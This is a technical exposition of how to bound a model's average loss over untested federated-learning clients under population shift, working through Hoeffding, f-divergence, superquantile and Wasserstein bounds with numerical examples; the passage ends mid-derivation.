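# Bounding a model's average risk over clients whose data distributions were not seen in evaluation

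## Clients, unseen clients and what a sample of clients can show

Federated learning trains and tests a machine-learning model on data that stays with separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. To test a model, a central server sends it to some of the clients. Each client runs the model on its own data and returns only its average loss, so the server never receives the data itself.

Developers run such tests before they release a model to many more clients than they tested. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Sani and Farnia, 2025) studies what the returned losses can establish about the untested clients. Its example is a mobile app whose developer can test only on users in Hong Kong but hopes to release it in New York. The developer wants a certificate, meaning an upper bound on the average loss in New York that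 is computed from the Hong Kong losses and holds with a stated probability if its assumptions are met. The paper's lay summary describes the usual case as a pilot deployment in a slightly different region, city or community.

### Two levels of sampling

Let $h$ be the model. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction between 0 and 1, where 0 is best. For a classifier the usual choice is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Client $k$ has a data distribution $P_k$ over pairs of an input $x$ and its correct label $y$, and the client's risk is the expected loss on that distribution:

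$$R(h,P_k)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_k}\left[\ell(y,h(x))\right].$$

Nobody can compute this number because $P_k$ is unknown. The client has only $n_k$ data points from $P_k$, and it reports their mean loss, $L_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\ell(y_i,h(x_i))$.

If clients A, B and C report losses of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, their mean loss is 0.117. That mean is informative about other clients only if the three are a sample from a larger population. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021) make this assumption explicit in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* They assume that each client's data distribution $P_k$ is drawn from a meta-distribution $\mu$, which is a probability distribution over data distributions, and that the client's data points are then drawn from $P_k$. The average risk is the expected client risk under $\mu$, $R(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}[R(h,P)]$.

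A test can therefore mislead at two levels. Yuan and colleagues call the difference between a model's loss on its training data and its risk on the clients who supplied that data the out-of-sample gap. The participation gap is the difference between the model's risk on those clients and its risk on clients who took no part in training. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) writes the total error as the sum of the two gaps. If all clients had the same data distribution, the participation gap would be zero. To measure both gaps, Yuan and colleagues hold out some clients entirely (20%, say) and then part of each remaining client's data. They found participation gaps on all six tasks they tried.

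The bounds below apply to a model that the developer fixed before drawing the test clients. Najafi and colleagues say their source network trained the model, but their proofs treat $h$ as given, and a model's losses on its own training data are probably too low. Testing on clients who took no part in the training is therefore safer.

### How new clients can differ from tested ones

The tested clients come from the source population $\mu$, and the model will be deployed to the target population $\mu'$. In the easiest case, $\mu'=\mu$, so each new client is another draw from the population the server has already sampled. A trial on a random subset of an app's existing users comes close to this case.

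The target may also contain the same kinds of client in new proportions. Suppose that clients like A, B and C each make up a third of the clients in Hong Kong, while in New York half are like B and a quarter are like each of the others. The average risk rises from 0.117 to $0.25\times0.10+0.5\times0.20+0.25\times0.05=0.1375$. The developer could calculate this new average without new measurements, but doesn't know the new proportions. Najafi and colleagues describe such shifts with an f-divergence, a measure of how strongly one distribution reweights another. Examples of f-divergences include the Kullback-Leibler and chi-square divergences.

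New York may also have clients whose data are unlike those of any tested client. Najafi and colleagues give the example of people who live by the sea and photograph it, which people in the mountains cannot do unless they travel. Reweighting the mountain users cannot produce a picture of the sea. For these shifts, they use the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that mass must move to turn one distribution into another. It can stay small even when the target includes kinds of clients that have probability zero in the source.

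For both kinds of shift, Najafi and colleagues assume that $\mu'$ is at most $\varepsilon$ from $\mu$, where the shift radius $\varepsilon$ is known.

### Why some link is necessary

If the developer assumes nothing about $\mu'$, the only valid certificate is 1, which every model satisfies. To see this, let $B$ be any certificate computed from the source clients' reports, so that its distribution depends on $\mu$ and not on $\mu'$. One possible $\mu'$ consists entirely of clients whose correct labels always differ from the model's predictions, and its average risk is 1. If the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $\mu'$, it holds with that probability for this one, so $B\geq 1$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

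Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that unlabeled inputs from the target are not enough, in general, to determine a classifier's accuracy there. Even with perfect knowledge of the source distribution and of the target inputs, one can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if those facts, together with one's assumptions about the shift, fix how labels depend on inputs in the target. They contrast two common assumptions, covariate shift, in which the probability of each label given the input stays the same, and label shift, in which the probability of each input given the label stays the same.

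A made-up example shows how much a model's error can differ between label shift and covariate shift. At the source hospital, half of the patients are ill. A sign appears in 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, and the model classifies every patient with the sign as ill. Its error is $0.5\times0.10+0.5\times0.30=20\%$. At the target hospital, 42% of patients have the sign, against 60% at the source. Either shift could produce the same unlabelled target data. Under label shift, the sign is as common among the ill and among the healthy as before, but only a fifth of the patients are ill, so the error is $0.2\times0.10+0.8\times0.30=26\%$. Under covariate shift, the probability of illness given the sign or its absence is unchanged. A quarter of the patients with the sign are healthy and an eighth of those without it are ill, so the error is $0.42\times0.25+0.58\times0.125\approx 18\%$.

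Methods that predict accuracy from unlabelled data, including Garg and colleagues' method, have done well in experiments. But *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) points out that relying on this record means assuming that the condition that made the methods work will also hold for future shifts. A shift radius is also an assumption, but it is at least explicit.

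### The bound when the population stays the same

With $\mu'=\mu$ the link is as strong as it can be, and the remaining uncertainty comes from sampling. The first part of Theorem 4.1 of Najafi and colleagues concerns $K$ clients who are independent draws from $\mu$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(\mu)\leq\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_k+\sqrt{\log\frac{K}{\delta}}\;\,O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt K}+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_k}}\right).$$

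Everything after the mean of the reports is sampling slack, added because the evaluation covered finitely many clients and data points. The $O$ omits a constant, and the logarithm is natural.

The proof rests on an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. In the form that Raskhodnikova (2024), in *Randomness in Computing*, teaches it, let $X_1,\dots,X_m$ be independent random variables between $a$ and $b$. The probability that their sum falls short of its expectation by $tm$ or more is at most $e^{-2mt^2/(b-a)^2}$, and the same limit applies to an excess of $tm$. For variables between 0 and 1, setting $e^{-2mt^2}=\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives

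$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

So with probability at least $1-\delta$ the expected mean exceeds the observed mean by no more than $t$.

Najafi and colleagues apply the inequality $K+1$ times and allow each application to fail with probability $\delta/(K+1)$. One application concerns the choice of clients. The risks $R(h,P_1),\dots,R(h,P_K)$ are independent, lie between 0 and 1 and have expectation $R(\mu)$, so

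$$R(\mu)\leq\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(h,P_k)+\sqrt{\frac{\log((K+1)/\delta)}{2K}}.$$

The other $K$ applications concern the data of each client in turn:

$$R(h,P_k)\leq L_k+\sqrt{\frac{\log((K+1)/\delta)}{2n_k}}.$$

The probability that at least one of the $K+1$ inequalities fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, which is $\delta$. Substituting the client inequalities into the first one gives the theorem, with the constants now visible:

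$$R(\mu)\leq\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_k+\sqrt{\frac{\log((K+1)/\delta)}{2K}}+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sqrt{\frac{\log((K+1)/\delta)}{2n_k}}.$$

(The printed proof has two slips here. It states the inequality about the choice of clients for a single client's risk where the argument needs the mean over $K$ clients, and it bounds the excess where the argument needs the shortfall. Neither affects the theorem, since Hoeffding's inequality covers the corrected versions with the same constants.)

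For 500 clients with 1,000 data points each and $\delta=0.05$, the slack is $0.096+0.068=0.164$. With ten data points each, the last term alone is 0.68, so the certificate is nearly useless.

### Why the per-client term is unnecessary

A bound on the average risk can omit that last term. The argument, which is derived here and is not in the paper, applies Hoeffding's inequality once to the reported losses, without using the clients' true risks as an intermediate step.

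The report $L_k$ depends only on client $k$'s distribution and data, and the clients are independent of one another, so the reports are independent. Each is an average of numbers between 0 and 1 and therefore lies between 0 and 1. Given $P_k$, every data point has expected loss $R(h,P_k)$, so $\mathbb{E}[L_k\mid P_k]=R(h,P_k)$. Taking the expectation over the draw of the client gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L_k]=\mathbb{E}_{P_k\sim\mu}[R(h,P_k)]=R(\mu).$$

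Hoeffding's inequality needs nothing more. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(\mu)\leq\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_k+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2K}}.$$

For $K=500$ and $\delta=0.05$ the slack is 0.055, a third of what it was, and it is the same whether each client holds a thousand data points or one. If the 500 reports average 0.117, as those of A, B and C do, the certificate is 0.171. With only A, B and C the slack would be 0.71, so three clients establish almost nothing. Reducing the slack to 0.01 takes about 15,000 clients.

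One data point per client is enough to bound the average risk, because this risk is the expected loss on the pooled distribution, the mixture obtained by drawing a client and then one data point from that client. Five hundred clients with one data point each give 500 independent draws from the mixture.

More data per client makes the observed mean more accurate. Suppose the loss is either 0 or 1 and the population is split equally among clients with risks of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05. The standard error of the mean over 500 clients is then 0.014 with one data point each and approaches 0.003 as the datasets grow. The bound from Hoeffding's inequality does not tighten, because it depends on the range of the reports, not their variance. Dataset size matters more when the developer wants to know about individual clients, such as the share whose loss exceeds some threshold.

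The derivation treats the sample sizes $n_k$ as fixed, so they must not depend on the client's distribution. A client with 50 photographs has to be as likely to have any given $P$ as a client with 5,000. Heavy users of a camera app probably break this condition, since they take different pictures as well as more of them. Even so, the plain mean of the reports still has expectation $R(\mu)$ if size and distribution come together as one independent draw per client and the data points are still draws from $P_k$ whatever the size. In that case $\mathbb{E}[L_k\mid P_k,n_k]=R(h,P_k)$, so each report has expectation $R(\mu)$. This no longer holds if the server excludes clients with little data.

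Weighting the reports by dataset size also changes the target. Yuan and colleagues allow for both equal weights and weights proportional to dataset size. If A and B have 100 data points each and C has 800, the weighted mean of their losses is 0.07, compared with an unweighted mean of 0.117. The weighted mean may be a sensible estimate of the loss per photograph, but it does not estimate the average over clients.

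Two departures from the idealised set-up have little effect on the bound. A real server draws clients from a finite list without repeats, which makes the draws dependent, but Hoeffding showed that his bound holds for such samples too. The new clients are also a particular group, whose average risk can differ from $R(\mu)$. For 100,000 new clients drawn from $\mu$, applying the inequality a second time adds 0.004 to the bound and a further 5% chance that it fails.

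### Clients who do not answer

The weak point in practice is the assumption that the tested clients are random draws from $\mu$. People who agree to try an unfinished app tend to have newer phones and more patience than other people. Morishita (2026), in *Who Trains Matters*, separates two stages of selection. At enrolment, device requirements, software versions and consent determine which clients the server can reach. Among the enrolled, battery level, network connection and local time determine who takes part in a given round. Morishita argues that researchers have studied participation far more than enrolment, and that even a perfect correction for participation leaves the bias from enrolment.

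Let $\mu_s$ be the population of clients who answer. Every step of the derivation above goes through with $\mu_s$ in place of $\mu$, so the certificate is valid for the average risk of clients like those who answered. For the whole population it may be false, and a larger sample makes matters worse. Suppose again that clients like A, B and C are equally common and that their reported losses equal their risks. Those like A and C agree to a test with probability 0.9, and those like B, whom the model serves worst, with probability 0.3. The mean loss among those who answer is

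$$\frac{0.9\times0.10+0.3\times0.20+0.9\times0.05}{0.9+0.3+0.9}=0.093,$$

while the true average is 0.117. With 500 answers the certificate comes to about 0.148, which is still true, but only because the slack happens to exceed the bias. With 10,000 answers the slack shrinks to 0.012 and the certificate to about 0.105, below the true average.

The standard remedy is to divide each report by the probability that a client of that type answers. Morishita works this out for training updates, and the same algebra applies to losses. If the server approaches $N$ clients and client $i$ answers with probability $p_i$, the sum of $L_i/p_i$ over those who answer, divided by $N$, has expectation $R(\mu)$. This holds if every type of client has some chance of answering and if, among clients with the same recorded characteristics, those who answer have the same expected loss as the rest. The correction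 also increases the slack, because a single term can now be as large as $1/0.3$. If the server approaches 1,000 clients and about 700 answer, the slack is 0.129, compared with 0.046 for 700 answers without the correction.

The server often has no records of people who never enrolled. Morishita suggests weighting the enrolled clients to match known population figures, such as the share of each region or device class. This removes only the part of the bias that those figures explain, which Morishita does not expect to be all of it in typical applications. *Asking the Crowd the Right Question* (2026) proves a more discouraging result, again about training. When reporting depends on a client's own bias, the clients who report can share a component of bias. Every weighted average whose weights sum to one contains that component in full, and comparing the reports does not reveal it. In a test,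 then, close agreement among the volunteers is no evidence that they resemble the people who declined.

A developer who knows only what share of the population would answer can still bound the average risk by assuming the worst about the rest. If that share is 80%, the other 20% could all have losses of 1, so the certificate rises from 0.171 to $0.8\times0.171+0.2=0.337$. That bound is safe but not very useful. A less pessimistic option is to assume that the whole population differs from the answering clients by a limited amount, which treats refusal as a shift like the one from Hong Kong to New York. In the example, clients like B are one in seven of those who answer and one in three of the population, so their weight must be multiplied by 7/3 and that of the others by 7/9. Reweighting cannot account for owners of phones that cannot run the app, because none of them ever answers.

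## When known kinds of client appear in new proportions

Suppose every kind of client in New York also exists in Hong Kong and only the proportions differ. The density ratio $w(P)$ is the factor by which clients with distribution $P$ are more common in the target population than in the source. In the earlier example, clients like B go from a third of the population to a half, so $w=1.5$ for them, while $w=0.75$ for clients like A and C. In general, $w=d\mu'/d\mu$. This ratio exists only if $\mu'$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $\mu$, meaning that any set of client distributions with probability zero in the source also has probability zero in the target.

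An f-divergence turns these ratios into a single number. Take a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$ and average $f(w)$ over the source population:

$$D_f(\mu'\|\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\left[f(w(P))\right].$$

The result is zero if the proportions stay the same and is never negative, because $w$ has mean 1 under $\mu$ and $f$ is convex. The chi-square divergence uses $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, which makes it the variance of the density ratio. The Kullback-Leibler divergence uses $f(t)=t\log t$. The shift in the example is 0.125 in chi-square and 0.059 in Kullback-Leibler, so a shift radius is meaningful only when $f$ is specified.

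### The worst admissible weights

Multiplying each source client's risk by its density ratio gives the target average:

$$R(\mu')=\int R(h,P)\,d\mu'(P)=\int w(P)\,R(h,P)\,d\mu(P)=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\left[w(P)\,R(h,P)\right].$$

This identity is known as importance weighting. A server that knew $w$ could estimate the target average from the source clients' reports. Since it does not, Theorem 5.2 of Najafi and colleagues takes the worst case over all weights that $w$ might assign to the sampled clients:

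$$\widehat B^*(\varepsilon)=\max_{0\leq\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K\leq\Lambda}\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\alpha_kL_k$$

subject to

$$\left|\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\alpha_k-1\right|\leq c_1\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{K}},\qquad \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^Kf(\alpha_k)\leq\varepsilon+c_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{K}}.$$

Here $\alpha_k$ stands for the unknown $w(P_k)$. The first constraint is normalisation. The true ratios average exactly 1 over the whole source population but only about 1 over $K$ sampled clients, hence the tolerance. The second constraint limits the divergence, with a tolerance for the same reason. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $f$ and on the cap $\Lambda=1+\kappa\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the theorem states,

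$$\sup_{\mu':\,D_f(\mu'\|\mu)\leq\varepsilon}R(\mu')\leq\widehat B^*(\varepsilon)+\sqrt{\log\frac K\delta}\;O\!\left(\frac1{\sqrt K}+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\frac1{\sqrt{n_k}}\right).$$

The proof shows that the true ratios of the sampled clients probably satisfy both constraints. If they do, the maximum is at least the mean weighted by the true ratios, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far that mean falls below $R(\mu')$.

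The server needs to query each client only once, for its ordinary loss $L_k$. Changing the proportions of clients does not change any client's distribution, so $L_k$ stays the same and only its weight varies. The objective is linear in the weights and the constraints are convex, so the server can easily solve the program. It can also reuse the same $K$ losses to try other radii or another $f$.

### The chi-square case

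With many clients the tolerances shrink to nothing, and the chi-square program then has a short solution. Let $\bar L$ be the mean of the reports and $v$ their variance (dividing by $K$), and write $\alpha_k=1+d_k$. The $d_k$ average zero and their squares average at most $\varepsilon$, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\alpha_kL_k=\bar L+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^Kd_k(L_k-\bar L)\leq\bar L+\sqrt{\varepsilon v}.$$

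Equality holds for $\alpha_k=1+\sqrt{\varepsilon/v}\,(L_k-\bar L)$ if none of these weights is negative. The worst target therefore gives each kind of client extra weight in proportion to how far its loss is above the mean.

For A, B and C, the mean is 0.1167 and the variance is 0.00389. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, the bound is $0.1167+0.5\times0.0624=0.148$. The table gives the solution for other radii, without sampling slack.

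| Shift radius (chi-square) | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Worst average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.76 | 0.131 |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 1.67 | 0.47 | 0.148 |
| 0.875 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.200 |

The square-root formula holds up to $\varepsilon=0.875$, where C's weight reaches zero. Above that value, the bound rises more slowly than the formula, and from $\varepsilon=2$ onward the worst target consists entirely of clients like B.

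The same calculation applies to the volunteers of the previous section, among whom only one in seven were clients like B. The chi-square shift from the volunteers to the whole population is 0.296. The volunteers' mean loss is 0.093 and the variance of their losses is 0.00245, so a radius of 0.30 gives a bound of 0.120, just above the true average of 0.117. To rely on this bound, the developer would have to know that a radius of 0.30 was large enough.

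### Reweighting clients or single data points

One could also pool the data and reweight individual data points. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the pooled distribution has mean loss 0.1167 and variance $0.1167\times0.8833=0.103$. The same formula with $\varepsilon=0.25$ gives $0.1167+0.5\times0.321=0.277$, nearly twice the earlier bound.

Differences between the clients' risks contribute 0.004 of the 0.103 variance, and the mix of right and wrong predictions within each client contributes the other 0.099. Reweighting clients uses only the first part, since it can make clients like B more common but leaves their risk at 0.20. Reweighting data points can make mistakes 2.4 times as common everywhere, as if every user took harder photographs.

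*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) bounds the average loss of the worst subpopulation of a given size, where the evaluator chooses the attributes that define a subpopulation. Choosing attributes such as age or region gives a mild version of the bound, and using the full input and label of each data point gives the most conservative one. A federated test of the kind described here uses the client's identity as the attribute.

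The data-point bound also holds when the proportions of clients shift, since such a shift changes the pooled distribution by no more than $\varepsilon$, and it covers some targets that the client bound does not. If every New Yorker took half their photographs like A and half like B, the client-level divergence would be infinite, because Hong Kong has no such clients. But the pooled distribution would differ only in its proportions, with a chi-square divergence of at most 0.5. The figure of 0.148 is appropriate only if the clients' own distributions stay the same.

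Small datasets make the distinction less clear, because the server receives reported losses rather than true risks. With $n$ data points per client, the variance of the reports is about $0.0039+0.099/n$. The bound is 0.148 with a thousand points per client, 0.175 with ten, and 0.277 again with one. Dataset size did not affect the bound for an unchanged population, but it does here, though the error usually makes the bound too high rather than too low.

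### How large can a weight be?

The proof of Theorem 5.2 applies Hoeffding's inequality to $w(P_k)R(h,P_k)$. The inequality requires this product to be bounded, so $w$ must be bounded too. Fixing the shift radius $\varepsilon$ does not bound $w$. Under chi-square, a kind of client with source share $p$ can become $1+\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-p)/p}$ times as common. If $\varepsilon=0.25$ and the kind makes up one in a thousand source clients, that factor is about 17. Najafi and colleagues assume for most of the proof that $w\leq\Lambda$ and derive a value for $\Lambda$ at the end.

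Let $S$ be the set of client distributions with $w\geq\Lambda$. They reason that the divergence is at least $\mu(S)f(\Lambda)$, so that $f(\Lambda)\leq\varepsilon/\mu(S)$. They then set $\mu(S)=\delta$ and invert $f$ for arguments above 1. Because the inverse is concave, it lies below its tangent at zero:

$$\Lambda\leq f^{-1}(\varepsilon/\delta)\leq1+\kappa\varepsilon,\qquad\kappa=\frac{(f^{-1})'(0)}{\delta}.$$

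Even where this works, $\kappa$ grows as $1/\delta$. It fails for chi-square because $f^{-1}(s)=1+\sqrt s$ has infinite slope at zero, which makes $\kappa$ infinite. Using the curve $f^{-1}$ itself instead of its tangent fixes this and gives $\Lambda=1+\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}=3.2$ for $\varepsilon=0.25$ and $\delta=0.05$. For Kullback-Leibler with $f(t)=t\log t$, the slope of $f^{-1}$ at zero is 1, so $\kappa=20$ and $\Lambda=6$. But this $f$ is negative between 0 and 1, so the divergence can be smaller than $\mu(S)f(\Lambda)$ and the first step fails. Using $t\log t-t+1$ makes $f$ non-negative without changing the divergence, but it also makes the slope infinite.

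Setting $\mu(S)=\delta$ is a more serious problem. It ensures only that clients with weights above $\Lambda$ make up at most a share $\delta$ of the source, but the server samples $K$ clients. If $S$ has mass $\delta$, the sample includes at least one client from $S$ with probability $1-(1-\delta)^K$. With $\delta=0.05$, this probability is 14% for three clients. For 500 clients it is practically certain, and about 25 of them would be expected to come from $S$. To keep the probability at 5% for 500 clients, $S$ would need a mass of about 0.0001 or less, and the chi-square cap $\Lambda$ would rise to 51. One term of the slack in the proof, $\Lambda\sqrt{\log((K+3)/\delta)/(2K)}$, would then be 4.9, although the loss cannot exceed 1. A larger sample would not help, because $\Lambda$ would grow as $\sqrt K$.

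This gap can make the theorem false for Kullback-Leibler, as a counterexample derived here shows. Suppose a model is always wrong for one source client in a million and always right for the rest. The server tests a million clients, each with so much data that its own sampling error is negligible. With probability 37%, the sample contains no bad clients, so all reports are zero and $\widehat B^*=0$. The theorem's slack, with $\Lambda=6$ and $\delta=0.05$, is 0.017. But a target within a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.25 can contain 2.7% bad clients, which makes its average risk 0.027. The bound therefore fails with probability 37%, although the theorem limits that probability to 5%. Under chi-square with the same radius, the share of bad clients can reach only 0.05%, which the slack easily covers.

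The choice of $f$ affects how accurately the worst-case average can be estimated. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) studies worst-case averages over f-divergence balls without any cap on the weights. It proves that if $f$ grows like $t^k$ with $k$ between 1 and 2, no method can guarantee an estimation error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$. For $k=1.5$, the best possible rate is $K^{-1/3}$. The rate is slower because a slower-growing $f$ lets a target put more weight on clients who are too rare to appear in the sample.

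### A bound that needs no cap

The chi-square problem has a second form, called its dual, which contains no weights:

$$\sup_{\mu':\,D_f(\mu'\|\mu)\leq\varepsilon}R(\mu')=\inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\sqrt{1+\varepsilon}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\left[(R(h,P)-\eta)_+^2\right]}\right\}.$$

The subscript $+$ replaces negative values by zero, and $\eta$ is a threshold that one may choose freely. Duchi and Namkoong derive this from a general dual that they credit to Ben-Tal and colleagues and to Shapiro. (Their chi-square divergence includes a factor of ½, so their radius is half of $\varepsilon$.)

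That the right-hand side is an upper bound takes one line to prove. Any density ratio within the radius has mean 1 and $\mathbb{E}[w^2]\leq1+\varepsilon$. Hence, for every $\eta$,

$$\mathbb{E}[wR]=\eta+\mathbb{E}[w(R-\eta)]\leq\eta+\mathbb{E}[w(R-\eta)_+]\leq\eta+\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(R-\eta)_+^2]},$$

where the last step is Cauchy-Schwarz. The individual values of $w$ can be as large as they like.

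Sampling now affects only the expectation of $(R-\eta)_+^2$, which is bounded because the loss is. Take $\eta=0$, fixed before the test. For A, B and C the mean squared loss is 0.0175, and $\sqrt{1.25\times0.0175}=0.148$, the same to three decimals as the optimal threshold gives. For a certificate, apply Hoeffding's inequality to the squared reports. They lie between 0 and 1, and their expectation is at least that of the squared risks, because noise in a report can only increase its mean square. With probability at least $1-\delta$, then,

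$$R(\mu')\leq\sqrt{(1+\varepsilon)\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^KL_k^2+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2K}}\right)}.$$

For 500 reports in the example's proportions and $\delta=0.05$, this is 0.30. That is well above the 0.171 for an unchanged population, but it requires no assumption about the largest density ratio.

Duchi and Namkoong also prove a finite-sample guarantee for the version in which the server picks the best $\eta$ after seeing the losses. It too requires only bounded losses, but its constants make it unusable at this scale. With $\varepsilon=0.25$ and 95% confidence, the guaranteed error is about 24 for 500 clients and does not fall below 1 until there are about half a million clients.

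### Capping the weights by assumption

A developer who wants bounded weights can simply make the bound the shift assumption. Choose a share $q$ and allow every target whose density ratio is at most $1/q$. This is the f-divergence version with $f$ equal to zero up to $1/q$ and infinite above it. Duchi and Namkoong and Li and colleagues both describe the resulting targets as subpopulations that make up at least a share $q$ of the source:

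$$\mu=a\,\mu'+(1-a)\,\mu''\quad\text{for some }a\geq q\text{ and some other population }\mu''.$$

The highest average risk among these targets is the mean risk of the worst-served share $q$ of the source clients, called the superquantile or, in finance, the conditional value-at-risk. It also has a dual, $\inf_\eta\{\eta+\mathbb{E}[(R-\eta)_+]/q\}$, where the minimizing $\eta$ is the risk that a share $q$ of clients exceed.

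For A, B and C with $q=0.5$, the worst half of the population consists of all the clients like B and half of those like A, so the bound is $(0.333\times0.20+0.167\times0.10)/0.5=0.167$. With $q=0.6$ the cap is 1.67, the same as B's weight in the chi-square solution for $\varepsilon=0.25$. The bound is then 0.156, compared with 0.148 for chi-square, because the cap limits only how far weights can rise, so clients like C can be given zero weight.

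The share $q$ is much easier to discuss than a chi-square radius, because a product manager can dispute a claim like "New York's clients resemble some half of Hong Kong's." Li and colleagues suggest setting $q$ from a known group. In a dataset for predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the least represented racial group among patients aged 50 or over makes up 5% of the patients, so $q=0.05$ covers all groups of at least that size. They also suggest starting from the largest tolerable loss and finding the smallest $q$ whose worst average stays within it. If the developer can tolerate a loss of 0.15, the smallest $q$ for A, B and C is two thirds, which is not reassuring because it leaves out many sizeable minorities.

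Small values of $q$ require large samples. In the finite-sample results of Li and colleagues, the error scales with $1/q$, as expected when only a share $q$ of the clients determines the answer. Their estimation problem is in one respect harder than that of a federated test, where each client's report already estimates its own risk. They observe a loss for each data point and must fit a second model to predict the expected loss of people with given attributes. Pillutla and colleagues also used superquantiles in federated learning, but Najafi and colleagues describe that work as concerned with optimisation and convergence.

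### The worst tested client as a ceiling

Because the weights average 1, none of these weighted averages can exceed the largest loss being averaged. Apart from slack, the bound therefore never exceeds the worst reported loss, which is 0.20 for A, B and C, however large the radius. A developer who sets $\varepsilon=10$ to be safe gets the same bound as one who sets $\varepsilon=2$.

The ceiling is computed from the sampled clients, so the target's risk can exceed it. Suppose that one Hong Kong client in a thousand is of a kind D with a risk of 0.9. A target with 1% of such clients is within a quite small chi-square radius of 0.081. But a test of 500 clients has a 0.61 probability of including no client of kind D, in which case the slack is the developer's only protection.

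If Hong Kong has no clients of kind D, even a very small share of them in New York makes the chi-square and Kullback-Leibler divergences infinite, so no finite radius includes New York. The certificate could still hold there because it depends only on the clients' risks. If New York's risks are distributed like a modest reweighting of Hong Kong's, the bound holds however different the photographs are, but checking this requires losses from New York.

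Harmless changes can also make the divergence infinite. If every phone in New York has a slightly brighter camera than any phone in Hong Kong, every client's distribution is new, even though the model's losses may hardly change. The Wasserstein distance stays small here.

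## When clients bring data of a new kind

A certificate that covers brighter cameras must account for how far the data move, which density ratios don't measure. For example, a Hong Kong client might have half of their photographs at brightness 0.2 and half at 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. A camera that adds 0.1 would put them at 0.3 and 0.7. The chi-square and Kullback-Leibler divergences between the two distributions are infinite, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.1.

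To define it, choose a cost $c(z,z')\geq0$ for turning a data point $z=(x,y)$ into $z'=(x',y')$, with $c(z,z)=0$. A transport plan from $P$ to $Q$ is a joint distribution $\pi$ of pairs $(z,z')$ in which $z$ has distribution $P$ and $z'$ has distribution $Q$. The distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_c(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\left[c(z,z')\right].$$

Let the cost be the difference in brightness. The plan that moves 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.7 has an average cost of 0.1. The crossed plan, which moves 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.3, has an average cost of 0.4. The distance is the smaller average, 0.1, in the same units as the cost.

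### From data points to clients

Najafi and colleagues define the distance between two meta-distributions in the same way. A plan $\nu$ now matches source clients with target clients, and matching $P$ with $Q$ costs $W_c(P,Q)$:

$$\mathbb{W}_c(\mu,\mu')=\inf_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_{(P,Q)\sim\nu}\left[W_c(P,Q)\right].$$

*Merging Rate of Opinions via Optimal Transport on Random Measures* (2023) calls this construction the "Wasserstein over Wasserstein" distance.

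Suppose that half of Hong Kong's clients are indoor photographers like the one above and half are outdoor photographers with every photograph at 0.8. New York has the same two kinds, but its cameras add 0.1. If we match indoor clients with indoor and outdoor with outdoor, the distance within each pair is 0.1. If we match Hong Kong's indoor clients with New York's outdoor clients and the reverse, the distances are 0.5 and 0.3, which average 0.4. The distance between the populations is the smaller of the two averages, which is again 0.1.

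A population that differs only in its proportions of each kind of client is also a finite distance from the old one. If New York used the old cameras but had 60% outdoor clients, a tenth of all clients would have to change from indoor to outdoor. The distance between those two kinds is 0.4, so the populations would be 0.04 apart. Changing the proportions of two very similar kinds of client would add almost no distance.

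The optimal transport distance stays finite because probability mass can move anywhere the transport cost is finite, even where the source has no data. If no move costs more than $R$, a share $p$ of entirely new data adds at most $pR$ to the distance. In *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, Blanchet and Murthy (2016) give this as their reason for preferring the distance to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which can be infinite between two distributions that produce the same samples with high probability.

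### The worst case and the price of shift

Suppose the model misreads every photograph with a brightness of 0.9 or more and reads all others correctly. Its average risk is 0 in Hong Kong and under any reweighting of Hong Kong's data. In New York, where the outdoor photographs now have a brightness of 0.9, its average risk is 0.5.

A certificate needs the highest expected loss among all distributions within the radius. Write $\ell(z)$ for $\ell(y,h(x))$. For a single data distribution $P$ and $\varepsilon>0$,

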